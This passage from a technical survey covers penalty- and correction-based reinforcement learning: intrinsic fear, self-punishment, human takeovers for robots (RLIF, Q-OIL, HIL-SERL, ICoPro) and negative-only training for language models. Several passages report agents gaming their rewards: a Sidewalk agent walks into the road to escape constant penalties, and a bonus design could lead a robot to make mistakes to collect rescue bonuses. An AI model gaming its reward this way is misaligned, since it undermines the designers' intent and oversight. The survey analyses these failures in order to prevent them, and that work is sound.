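The second theorem covers a fear model that makes errors because it learned from a limited number of examples. These errors add a loss that is proportional to λ and shrinks as the number of examples grows. For example, suppose the model wrongly gives a score of 0.3 to safe states where the best policy spends 10% of its time. This adds 0.03 to the policy's average fear, and the largest possible loss rises from 0.005 to 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.02. Missed dangers don't increase this loss, but they leave the agent without a warning. Neither theorem guarantees that the disasters will stop.

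Potential-based shaping has a stronger guarantee, since it leaves the best policy unchanged, but only because it later offsets each penalty, which intrinsic fear never does. In the grid whose designer forgot about the hazard, the best policy under the faulty reward goes straight through H, so ε is large and the bound allows a large loss of that reward. The designer wants this loss because it comes from the agent taking the other route.

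### From a hill to Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed their first test, Adventure Seeker, so that an agent could easily learn the solution and easily forget it. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move takes the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the player's position before the move, so the reward is larger higher up the hill. Going past either end is a disaster and ends the attempt.

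The best policy is to go right below a certain height and left above it. The DQN soon found a policy close to this, but then kept switching between it and one that always went right. Its rate of falls settled at a constant level despite further training. With a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts.

In Cart-Pole, a disaster meant dropping the pole or running off the screen. The DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 disasters. Some agents with intrinsic fear survived for millions of moves with only a few hundred disasters, but others failed until the researchers widened the danger zone.

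The researchers also tested two other explanations for the DQN's trouble on these small tasks. The first was that Q-learning learns from actions chosen by older policies, but a variant based on Sarsa, which learns from the agent's current behaviour, had the same problem. The second was that the DQN didn't replay its failures often enough, but sampling them more often did not help.

In three Atari games, each lost life counted as a disaster, the fear radius was 5 and λ was 0.5. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the DQN in all three, though for different reasons:

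| Game | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|
| Seaquest | About as many deaths as the DQN, but a much higher score |
| Asteroids | A clear improvement over the DQN |
| Freeway | Rapid learning, while the DQN never scored |

Freeway awards points only for getting a chicken across a road. The DQN never got across in the time allowed, so it had no success to forget. Intrinsic fear helped by giving the agent a useful signal before it scored its first point. In Seaquest, the agent died less often early in training, then accepted more deaths in exchange for a higher score. A penalty of 0.5 was evidently too small to prevent this.

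The ordinary DQN received no extra penalty for a disaster, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the danger zone and its buffer. The claim that a plain penalty would have failed depends on the argument about forgetting and on evidence from elsewhere, such as the Pong agent.

### How wide the danger zone should be

In the failed Cart-Pole runs, the fear model recognised danger too late. It gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a disaster, when the pole was already falling and no action could save it. In the successful runs, the scores often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning while it could still recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore set the fear radius to 20. On the hill, a radius of 5 was enough because the player can turn round in a few moves. Lipton and colleagues found that a larger radius than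 prior knowledge suggested often worked best.

But a zone that is too wide can cover the best route. In the six-square grid, the safe route runs from A through B, C and D to the goal, and C is right above the hazard. Suppose the agent has only ever fallen from C, the fear model gives every danger state a score of 1, and λ is 5:

| Fear radius | Danger states | Value of the safe route |
|---|---|---|
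| No fear | None | 7.29 |
| 1 | C | 7.29 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.79 |
| 2 | B and C | 7.29 − 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.21 |

With a radius of 1, the agent still goes to the goal, but with a radius of 2 it does better by bumping into the wall at A forever, for a return of 0. Lowering λ to 3 would raise the value of the route to the goal to 1.59, so a designer who widens the zone may also have to reduce the fear factor.

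In some tasks, the best policy works right next to disaster, so any penalty for being near it counts against doing the job well. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets a higher reward for a closer shave, up to the point where it cuts the customer. They also expect the method to fail if a single action can cause a disaster from any state, because there would be no approaching danger to recognise.

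### Punishing only the end of the game

*Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei, 2020) uses a much simpler penalty, called *self-punishment*. It subtracts a fixed amount p from the agent's reward whenever a move ends the game, and it needs no classifier or danger buffer. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, missing the ball normally earns 0, the same as most ordinary moves. With the penalty, a miss that ends the game earns −p, so the agent can immediately distinguish it from those moves.

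Bonyadi and colleagues argue that self-punishment preserves the order of all policies because every game ends, so every policy loses the same penalty p. This is true only without discounting. Their experiments used γ = 0.99, so later penalties count for less. With p = 1, the penalty lowers the return, measured from the start of the game, by about 0.90 if the game ends after 10 moves and by less than 0.01 if it ends after 500. A policy that earns a return of 1 and ends after 10 moves would drop to 0.10, below a policy that earns 0.5 and lasts 500 moves. The penalty therefore favours long games, which is often what the designer wants, but it can change which policy is best. It also applies to games that end in victory, although a large reward for winning would usually outweigh it.

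The researchers tried penalties from 1 to 200 on eight Atari games, and a penalty of 1 gave the largest average improvement. They suspect that larger penalties made the network's updates too big.

The main test covered 30 games and combined self-punishment with *reward backfill*, which passes part of each reward back to the unrewarded moves before it. The combination improved a plain DQN in at least 26 games and two stronger versions in 19 each. The largest gain was 2,800%, but in some games performance fell by up to half. Because the agents received both changes at once, these results don't show how much self-punishment contributed. Adding trainable noise to the network, an existing method, improved one of the stronger versions in 27 games.

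Ms. Pac-Man shows the weakness of punishing only the last move. When ghosts close in from both sides, the player will die whatever it does next, and its mistake was entering the corridor earlier. Self-punishment penalizes only the final move, so it relies on Q-learning to propagate the penalty back to that mistake. A fear radius long enough to reach the corridor's entrance would penalize the mistake directly, though it would also penalize some harmless moves along the way.

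### Fear without a first disaster

An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience some disasters before it can learn to fear them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead train the fear model on examples provided beforehand.

In their test, Sidewalk, the agent walks on a pavement beside a road and sees only what is in front of it. Stepping into the road ends the attempt but brings no penalty. The researchers recorded 38 sequences of three moves that approached the road and 38 that didn't, and a network with a memory learned to tell them apart. During training, the network compared the agent's latest three views with the stored examples and gave a penalty if its confidence in a match exceeded a threshold.

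The same group repeated the test with 26 examples in Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives the average length of an attempt, out of a maximum of 150 steps:

| Training | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 116.9 |
| Penalty at every step, no threshold | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 126.4 |
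| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 142.2 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 133.8 |

The constant penalty, an earlier method from the same group, made things much worse. In the 2025 test, it subtracted about 0.5 from the agent's reward at each step. Dying carried no penalty, so the agent could avoid further penalties by walking into the road. A fear signal has to be close to zero in safe places, or it gives the agent a reason to end the attempt.

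With a threshold of 0.60, agents stayed alive longer, and in 2026 the difference from plain PPO was statistically significant over five runs. But they hardly ever reached the goal. The average task reward was close to zero in every row, compared with 0.77 for a method that started from a good policy. Attempt length is also an awkward measure, because an agent that reaches the goal quickly has a short attempt too. Sanchez and colleagues say in the later paper that the agent doesn't solve the task.

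That paper also tests what happens when the best route passes close to danger. In a version of Car Racing where touching the grass ends the attempt, the car has to drive between two dangerous edges. Agents trained to avoid driving like the off-road examples lasted 18 to 25 steps, while plain PPO lasted 33. Agents rewarded for resembling examples of driving in the middle of the road lasted 81 to 88 steps, but they covered less of the track and earned at most 2.1 from the task's own reward, compared with 4.7 for plain PPO.

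The memory in these experiments stays fixed while the agent trains, so a mistaken fear persists, which Sanchez and colleagues list as a limitation. The problem is milder in intrinsic fear because its model keeps learning, but old danger labels stay in the buffer, which preserves false warnings along with true ones.

### Letting the fear factor adjust itself

Choosing λ by hand is difficult, as the range of values in Lipton and colleagues' experiments (0.5 to 40) suggests. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the designer choose an acceptable average level of fear instead. The program raises λ when the agent's average fear is above this level and lowers it when the average is below. Their fear signal combines the predicted probability of a crash or traffic violation with the prediction's uncertainty, so it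 can also rise in unfamiliar places.

They calculate the penalty for the crash itself separately. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, λ is 1, and a crash becomes unavoidable at most 5 moves before it happens. A reckless driver could earn up to 4.9 in those moves, while the worst safe driver earns nothing and may lose up to 1 through fear. Because the crash comes 5 moves later, its penalty is discounted by 0.99⁵, so it has to exceed (4.9 + 1) / 0.99⁵, or about 6.2. If a crash can become unavoidable 50 moves ahead, the penalty has to exceed about 67. Lipton and colleagues' theorem limits how much reward a good policy can lose through fear, whereas this calculation sets a penalty large enough that a driver can't gain by crashing.

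Hu and colleagues tested their system, SAGE, on 100 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic that it had not trained on. When they made the other cars behave more dangerously, SAGE crashed in 13.2% of scenarios. An earlier method with a learned fear signal crashed in 29.0%, and SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method without one, crashed in 43.8%. The improvement can't be attributed to the fear signal alone, because during training SAGE also handed control to an expert driving program whenever its fear signal rose too high, and then learned to imitate the expert.

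## Taking the controls from a robot

The expert that took over from SAGE was a program, but for most robots it is a person with a hand controller. The person watches the robot train, takes over when it gets into trouble and gives back control afterwards. The timing of a takeover shows roughly when the robot went wrong, and the person's actions show what to do instead. Neither signal is fully reliable, because people can be slow to step in and clumsy at controlling the robot. The main methods differ in which of these signals they use.

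### Copying the rescue

The simplest way for a robot to learn from a person is *behavioural cloning*, in which it trains on recorded demonstrations to choose the action that the person chose in each state. Small errors then take it into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

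Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) in 2011 to deal with this. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels the states it visited with the right actions, and the robot retrains on all the labels collected so far. The examples now come from the states the robot reaches, and the bound on the error grows only in proportion to the task's length.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that labelling states one by one is awkward when a robot is moving. In HG-DAgger, a 2018 variant of DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly, and the robot trains on the person's actions.

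Both methods treat the person's action as the right answer. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid getting into that position. Copying also gives the robot no way to become better than the person.

### Takeovers as ordinary experience

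A robot can also learn from a takeover without copying it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes a system called HIL-SERL. A classifier trained to detect success from camera images gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Each training batch takes half its data from a replay buffer of 20 to 30 demonstrations and half from a second buffer of experience collected during training.

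When a person takes over, the program stores their actions and the results so the robot can learn from them. The learning algorithm is related to Q-learning, so it can use actions that someone else chose. If the person's move leads to success, its Q-value rises. If the robot later finds a faster way, that move gets a higher Q-value, and the robot doesn't have to keep copying the person.

Robots learned to assemble a timing belt, flip an object in a pan and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, among other tasks, with one to two and a half hours of training on each. They succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. They succeeded about twice as often on average as robots that imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. An earlier version of the system used demonstrations but no corrections, and Luo and colleagues report that corrections were crucial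 on the harder tasks.

HIL-SERL does not directly use the person's decision to step in. It does not penalize the move that led to the takeover, and in some methods that move can even get credit for the person's success. Suppose a robot makes a mistake and a person takes over and finishes the task five moves later, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, an algorithm that trains on recorded returns credits the mistake with 0.9⁵ = 0.59, although the robot would have earned 0 by itself. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a different group, raises this problem with an algorithm called Max-Q. HIL-SERL is less prone to it because it values the state after a mistake by what the robot itself would do next.

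### Penalising the move before the takeover

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) trains a robot using a person's decisions to take over. The robot's last move before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other move gets 0. The program also stores the person's actions, but the robot doesn't have to imitate them. Training doesn't use the task's own reward.

The penalty reaches earlier moves through the value estimates. Suppose the robot always follows the same path, a person takes over at the end of it, and no more takeovers follow. With γ = 0.9, the states along the path have these values:

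| Steps before the penalised move | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the state | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.73 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |

Five steps before the penalised move, the −1 has shrunk to 0.9⁵ × (−1) = −0.59. Another move from that state that leads to a route without takeovers is worth 0, so the robot will prefer it. The car in the braking example can therefore learn to avoid the approach to the collision as well as the last moment before it. Luo and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, which makes the penalty five steps back −0.95. Intrinsic fear also penalises the approach to a disaster, but the designer has to choose how far back the danger zone reaches.

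The method depends on people stepping in at the right times. A robot that stands still earns 0, the highest possible return, unless the person treats standing still as a mistake. Luo and colleagues assume that the person compares the robot's action with the one they would take, and is likely to take over if their own is better by more than some margin, δ. In the simulations, the program took over about 95% of the time when the gap was larger than δ and about 5% of the time when it was smaller.

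The person's judgement can be better than their driving. Under these assumptions, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best policy. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, the standard the person judges by is worth 9, and their own driving is worth 6. Apart from an error term that grows with δ, RLIF can fall short by at most 1, while the corresponding limit for DAgger is 4.

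The RLIF paper tests its method in three simulated tasks, with programs of varying skill as the experts. In Pen, a robotic hand turns a pen to a target position, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Walker is a robot with two legs, and Hopper is a robot with one. In both tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task | RLIF, average | Best DAgger variant, average | RLIF, weakest expert | Best DAgger variant, weakest expert |
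|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 28.5 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.4 | 102.9 | 20.1 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 51.3 | 108.0 | 25.2 |

According to the paper's introduction, RLIF is on average two to three times better than the best DAgger variants, but these averages put the ratios at 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. The advantage is much larger with the weakest experts, as the theory predicts, and can disappear with a strong one. With the best expert in Walker, one DAgger variant scored 112.7 and RLIF scored 109.0.

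The comparison also favours RLIF in how takeovers were timed. In Walker, the program that decided when to take over for RLIF used value estimates from a near-perfect policy, even when the expert controlled the robot poorly. The DAgger variants got takeovers either at random or when the robot's action differed too much from the expert's. RLIF can make up for an expert's poor control, but it depends on well-timed takeovers. When Luo and colleagues had a poor judge decide when to take over, RLIF's average in Walker fell to about 50, below the best DAgger variant's 67.

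RLIF was also tested on a real robot arm, with an experienced person supervising. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

### When people step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real people would step in at the right times. It recorded eight people, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 moves, of which people made about 40,000.

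The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's actions. The actions just before a takeover were about as good as the robot's other actions. But the value of the robot's situation had usually levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps, so people were responding to stalled progress rather than to single bad actions.

The participants may have been following instructions, though. Teegavarapu and colleagues told them when to intervene, and say that participants stepped in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions included that criterion, they partly explain the finding.

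A stall is also hard to turn into an accurate prediction. The researchers wrote a rule that predicts a takeover from recent progress, and compared it with one that looks only at the current action:

| Rule | Share of takeovers it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 61% | 18% |
| Current action | 45% | 11% |
| Random, at the true rate | 8% | 8% |

The progress rule worked best with a threshold of −0.158 over nine steps. At that setting, it flags a stall when the value clearly falls, but not when the robot is merely standing still.

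A larger study also found that the robot's recent history matters, but its evidence about progress is less clear. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who could grab a real robot arm and push it as it put shaped blocks into holes. The study's model predicted takeovers better from seven features of the robot's motion combined than from the efficiency of the robot's path alone. However, removing one of the seven, the distance to the goal, improved the predictions for all except the latest takeovers.

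This doesn't directly contradict the smaller study, since distance to the goal is a cruder measure than a trained estimate of value. The robots also behaved differently. The arm in the larger study followed preplanned paths, some of them towards the wrong hole, so it could move steadily even when it was making a mistake. Many participants didn't step in until it had nearly finished.

For RLIF, these findings mean the −1 often falls on a move no worse than the ones before it. The value estimates carry the penalty back to earlier moves, but the robot needs more experience to work out which move caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues also note that people step in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. RLIF could then penalize good moves as the robot improves.

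ReF-HIL penalizes more moves. It lowers the value of up to ten moves before each takeover, relative to the move that a policy trained on successful human examples would have made. In five real tasks, robots trained this way reached a 90% success rate after 18 to 63 minutes of active training.

### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured the quality of the corrections. For each move, they divided the time the robot would then need to reach the goal by the time it would need after the best move. This ratio averaged 3.16 for moves during takeovers and 1.91 for moves in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from success than before.

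Even so, the person's move was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. The corrections were useful guidance, but not good enough to copy exactly.

A person may also have a different solution in mind from the robot's. The robot might be learning to grasp an object from the left while the person keeps steering it to the right. An algorithm that requires the robot to copy the person would make it mix the two approaches. By the end of training, the robot's own choices were generally at least as good as the person's in the same states.

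### A bonus for the rescue

Q-OIL (Q-optimistic intervention learning) therefore treats a takeover as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus, b, to the task's reward for each of the person's moves. It also trains the policy to imitate these moves, but with a low weight.

The bonus could easily make matters worse. Suppose a robot at X is three moves from finishing, which earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The right move is worth 0.9² = 0.81. A mistake takes the robot to Y, where a person makes a rescue move that leaves two more moves to finish. Without the bonus, the rescue is worth 0.81 and the mistake is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the robot should prefer the right move.

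If the rescue earns a bonus of 0.2, its value rises to 1.01. Ordinary Q-learning passes this back to the mistake, which is now worth 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909. The robot learns to choose the mistake over the right move because the mistake leads to a rescue. Any bonus above 0.09 has this effect here. If the rescue took the robot back to X, it could repeat the mistake to collect another bonus, like the bicycle.

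Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates. The task estimate ignores the bonus. The optimistic estimate adds the bonus for the current move, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task estimate:

optimistic target = task reward + bonus + γ × task estimate in the next state

| Move | One estimate with the bonus | Task estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right move at X | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
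| Mistake at X | 0.909 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Rescue at Y | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.01 |

The robot uses the optimistic estimate to choose its actions. This gives it an extra reason to try the rescue at Y but no reason to make the mistake at X.

Teegavarapu and colleagues confirmed in a 20-by-20 grid that, with a single estimate, the bonus spread to all the squares the agent had visited and the agent got stuck. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

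They argue that the bonus does no lasting harm, because takeovers become rarer as the robot improves and so make up a shrinking share of its stored experience. But training may stop before that share gets small. In their two hardest real tasks, people made 18% and 11% of the moves over the whole of training.

### Q-OIL with people and real robots

Four people then supervised a simulated arm on two tasks with six methods, for 48 runs. Q-OIL reached the highest success rate and needed fewer takeovers than the methods from other groups. HG-DAgger learned to some extent but relied too heavily on the people's imperfect moves. RLIF and a method that uses takeovers the way HIL-SERL does both failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 moves on one task and 12,000 on the other.

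Both methods had worked well in their inventors' tests, so these failures apply to short training runs with these supervisors. In simulations with a perfect expert, most of the methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest expert.

One person supervised three tasks on a real robot arm: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. The tests were small, with 10 attempts each for the shirt and the peg and 20 for the pen.

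The hardest tests used two arms and a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers trained this model on 25 demonstrations per task and then froze it. A smaller policy learned to adjust the large model's movements with the help of takeovers. One task was to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. The other was to pick up a test tube of coffee beans and pour the beans into a beaker.

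The comparison method, called BC+RL, was the best of the earlier baselines. It is the same as Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus:

| Task | Test attempts per method | Full success, Q-OIL | Full success, BC+RL | Moves made by people, Q-OIL | Moves made by people, BC+RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle in backpack | 30 | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
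| Coffee beans | 10 | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Both methods learned the first half of each task but differed on the second. For the backpack, 15 successes against none is very unlikely to be luck in the test attempts. For the coffee beans, 7 against 3 is weak evidence, since two equally good policies would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five. Each method also seems to have had only one training run per task, so luck in training could explain part of either difference.

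### Learning what the person prefers

A takeover also shows a preference, since the person chose their own action over the robot's. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both actions and trains the policy to move towards the person's and away from the robot's. A second network sets how strongly to do this in each state. An old correction counts for less if the robot's current choice has a higher Q-value than the person's action.

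They compared OHP-RL with five other methods on a real arm. The table shows success rates without human help for OHP-RL and three of the others, including SiLRI, which learns to imitate the takeovers alongside reinforcement learning:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

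Mo and colleagues then repeated the sandbag task with cruder takeovers, in which the person moved the arm away from danger but didn't help it towards the goal. SiLRI fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL fell from 68% to 52%. The pattern resembles the one in the work on CLIC, the method that learns sets of acceptable actions from directional corrections. In that work, errors in the teacher's actions did the most harm to a policy that copied them exactly.

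The moments before a takeover can provide preferences too. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use 876 of the corrections from the study with 120 people. They build one set of comparisons by assuming that the person's path was better than the path the robot had planned. They build another by assuming that the robot's situation got steadily worse up to the takeover, so each moment was better than the next. A network then learns values that fit these comparisons. RLIF's penalties also produce values that fall as a takeover approaches, but the discount fixes the size of each fall, whereas this network learns it from the data.

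In early tests, the comparisons from before the takeover predicted more accurately when a person would step in than those from after it, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. The comparisons from after the takeover were better for working out where the person wanted the block to go. A model that combined the two sets did well at both tasks, including for people it had not trained on.

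Wang and Fitzgerald also tried a version in which the robot does well at first and then gets worse, but the simple decline predicted takeovers better. Comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing every pair, which suggests that a takeover is better evidence of a recent decline than of a ranking of everything the robot did. Nobody has yet used these values to train a robot, so it isn't clear whether they would reduce takeovers.

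Timing can also help a robot respond during a correction. Wang and colleagues tried to infer the person's intended goal from when they took over, where they grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it. This combination worked better than timing alone or the grab and push alone, except for the latest takeovers. Once the person had let go, the arm was usually so close to the goal that timing added nothing.

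### Corrections and a flawed reward

A takeover requires someone to watch the robot all the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents ICoPro, a method that avoids this by showing the person short recordings of the agent's behaviour. The person can name a better action for one moment in each recording, or skip the recording if nothing looks wrong. The agent also learns from a *proxy reward*, which describes the task only roughly. The researchers expect the corrections and the proxy reward to be wrong in different situations, so that each can make up for the other's errors.

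In the version of the grid where the designer forgot about the hazard, the proxy reward makes going right from A, through the hazard, worth 9. Going up, along the safe route, is worth 7.29. Suppose a person marks "up" as the better move. ICoPro then requires the Q-value of "up" to exceed that of every other move by a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.5, the error to correct is

(9 + 0.5) − 7.29 = 2.21

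Training on this error raises the estimate for "up" and lowers the estimate for "right" until the error reaches zero.

ICoPro repeats three phases. The agent first acts and collects corrections. It then trains only on the corrections until its choices match most of them. Finally, it trains on both the proxy reward and the corrections, which lets the effect of the corrections spread to other states. In this phase, the proxy reward pulls the two estimates in the grid back towards 9 and 7.29, while the correction keeps pushing the estimate for "up" above the other.

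People label at most 1% of the agent's moves, but the program trains on equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled moves, so it reuses each correction often and gives it extra weight. For states without a label, it also trains the agent to keep choosing what a slightly older copy of itself would choose. This makes training more stable and reduces the number of labels needed.

Spreading corrected values is useful if the corrected state is a normal part of the task. If the agent reaches that state only by mistake, raising its value could make the mistake look better. Q-OIL's second estimate guards against this.

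Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on simulated highway driving and ten Atari games, using trained agents to provide the labels. With the larger number of labels, ICoPro scored 61.5 in Boxing. An agent that learned from the same proxy reward without labels scored 2.0, and one that learned only from the labels, in the style of HG-DAgger, scored 25.0. ICoPro usually did best in the other games too, though in Alien an agent that simply copied the labels did equally well.

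The Atari tests mainly show that labels speed up learning. They provide little evidence on whether labels can correct a wrong reward, because the labellers had learned from the same reward that served as the proxy. The highway tests are more relevant to that question, since there the labeller had learned from a different reward. ICoPro also performed well when up to a quarter of the labels were random.

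In a small trial, real people gave fewer than 500 labels per task. In the game Seaquest, they wanted the agent to rescue divers, which the proxy reward did not properly reward. ICoPro's agent rescued 3.2 divers per game on average, compared with 2.1 for an agent that only copied the labels and 1.9 for the trained agent that had served as the labeller.

In the highway task, the proxy reward penalised only crashes, and people taught the agent to overtake at high speed. The agent trained on both crashed in 22% of test drives, compared with 41% for an agent that only copied the labels. With a 22% crash rate, it still needs someone ready to take the controls.

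## Rule-checked penalties for language-model agents

A program can check every move an agent makes if someone can define what counts as a mistake. This is often possible for language models, where a program can compare the model's final answer with a known one or run its code against tests. Researchers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model normally learns from its right and wrong answers together, so it is hard to tell how much of its progress comes from correction.

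### Learning only from wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested reward and penalty separately. They trained one copy of a model only to make its correct answers more probable, and another only to make its wrong answers less probable. Both copies trained on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each.

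The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of test problems. Each figure is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in the given number of attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
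| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With penalties alone, the model did almost as well on a single attempt as it did with GRPO, although training never reinforced a correct answer. Rewards alone narrowed the model's range, and given 256 attempts, it solved fewer problems than before training. The AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, so 50.0% and 53.3% differ by one problem.

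Penalties work here because they shift probability from a wrong token to the other tokens, mostly those that were already likely. Suppose the next token is "6" with probability 0.5, "7" with 0.4 and "2" with 0.1. The model writes "6" and gets the answer wrong. The update lowers the score of "6" in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. It raises the score of "7" in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and that of "2" in proportion to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With a step size of 1, the three probabilities become 0.396, 0.497 and 0.107. If the model had written "7" and earned a reward, the update would have lowered the scores of both alternatives, even if "2" was the start of another correct solution.

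Under the same formula, penalties preserve most of what the model knows. A wrong answer also contains ordinary grammar, but the update to a token with a probability of 0.99 is proportional to only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The updates also stop once the model stops making mistakes, so they don't keep concentrating probability on one solution.

This approach depends on the model already having a fair chance of producing the right answer. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at maths. Training with penalties alone also made performance decline after hundreds of updates, but it did not decline when they also rewarded correct answers at a tenth of the penalties' weight.

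### Checks that can only reject

A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes two tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this imbalance for several kinds of check, using answers from Qwen3-4B before training:

| Task | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers rejected |
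|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO (also programming) | A few public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | Format and permitted values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench maths | The model looks for errors in its own work | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

NOPO trains only on rejected answers and limits the penalties in two ways. First, the penalty on an answer fades once the answer is clearly less probable than it was under the original model. Second, NOPO multiplies the penalties by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each of the 12 rejected ones gets a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is 0, because the model can learn from a rejection what to avoid but not what to do instead.

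Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts after NOPO, 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% without training. NOPO's advantage depends on having many attempts. On CodeContests, GRPO did better at the first attempt despite the faulty check, solving 37.2% of problems, while NOPO solved 26.9%, barely above the untrained model's 25.0%. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0% and GRPO 48.5%.

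In these tests, Xu and colleagues evaluated the models on the same problems used in training, though training used the weaker checks. On three other programming benchmarks, the CodeContests model still did better with NOPO, averaging 29.5% against 23.3% with GRPO. On OlympiadBench, where the check caught only about a tenth of the errors, NOPO had almost no advantage. NOPO also has the instability that Zhu and colleagues found, so Xu and colleagues monitored the randomness of the model's output and, if it got out of control, used the last version of the model saved before then.

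### When every attempt fails

NOPO skips any group in which every attempt fails. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group either, as in the grid example when all eight rollouts fell into the hazard. These groups are common on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts fails all eight in about two-thirds of its groups.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) counted the wasted updates on a task made of linked file operations. With GRPO, 65% of updates had no effect because every attempt in the group had failed with the same score. DAPO, a variant that replaces these groups with new ones, reduced this to 54% but had to generate 5.6 times as many attempts.

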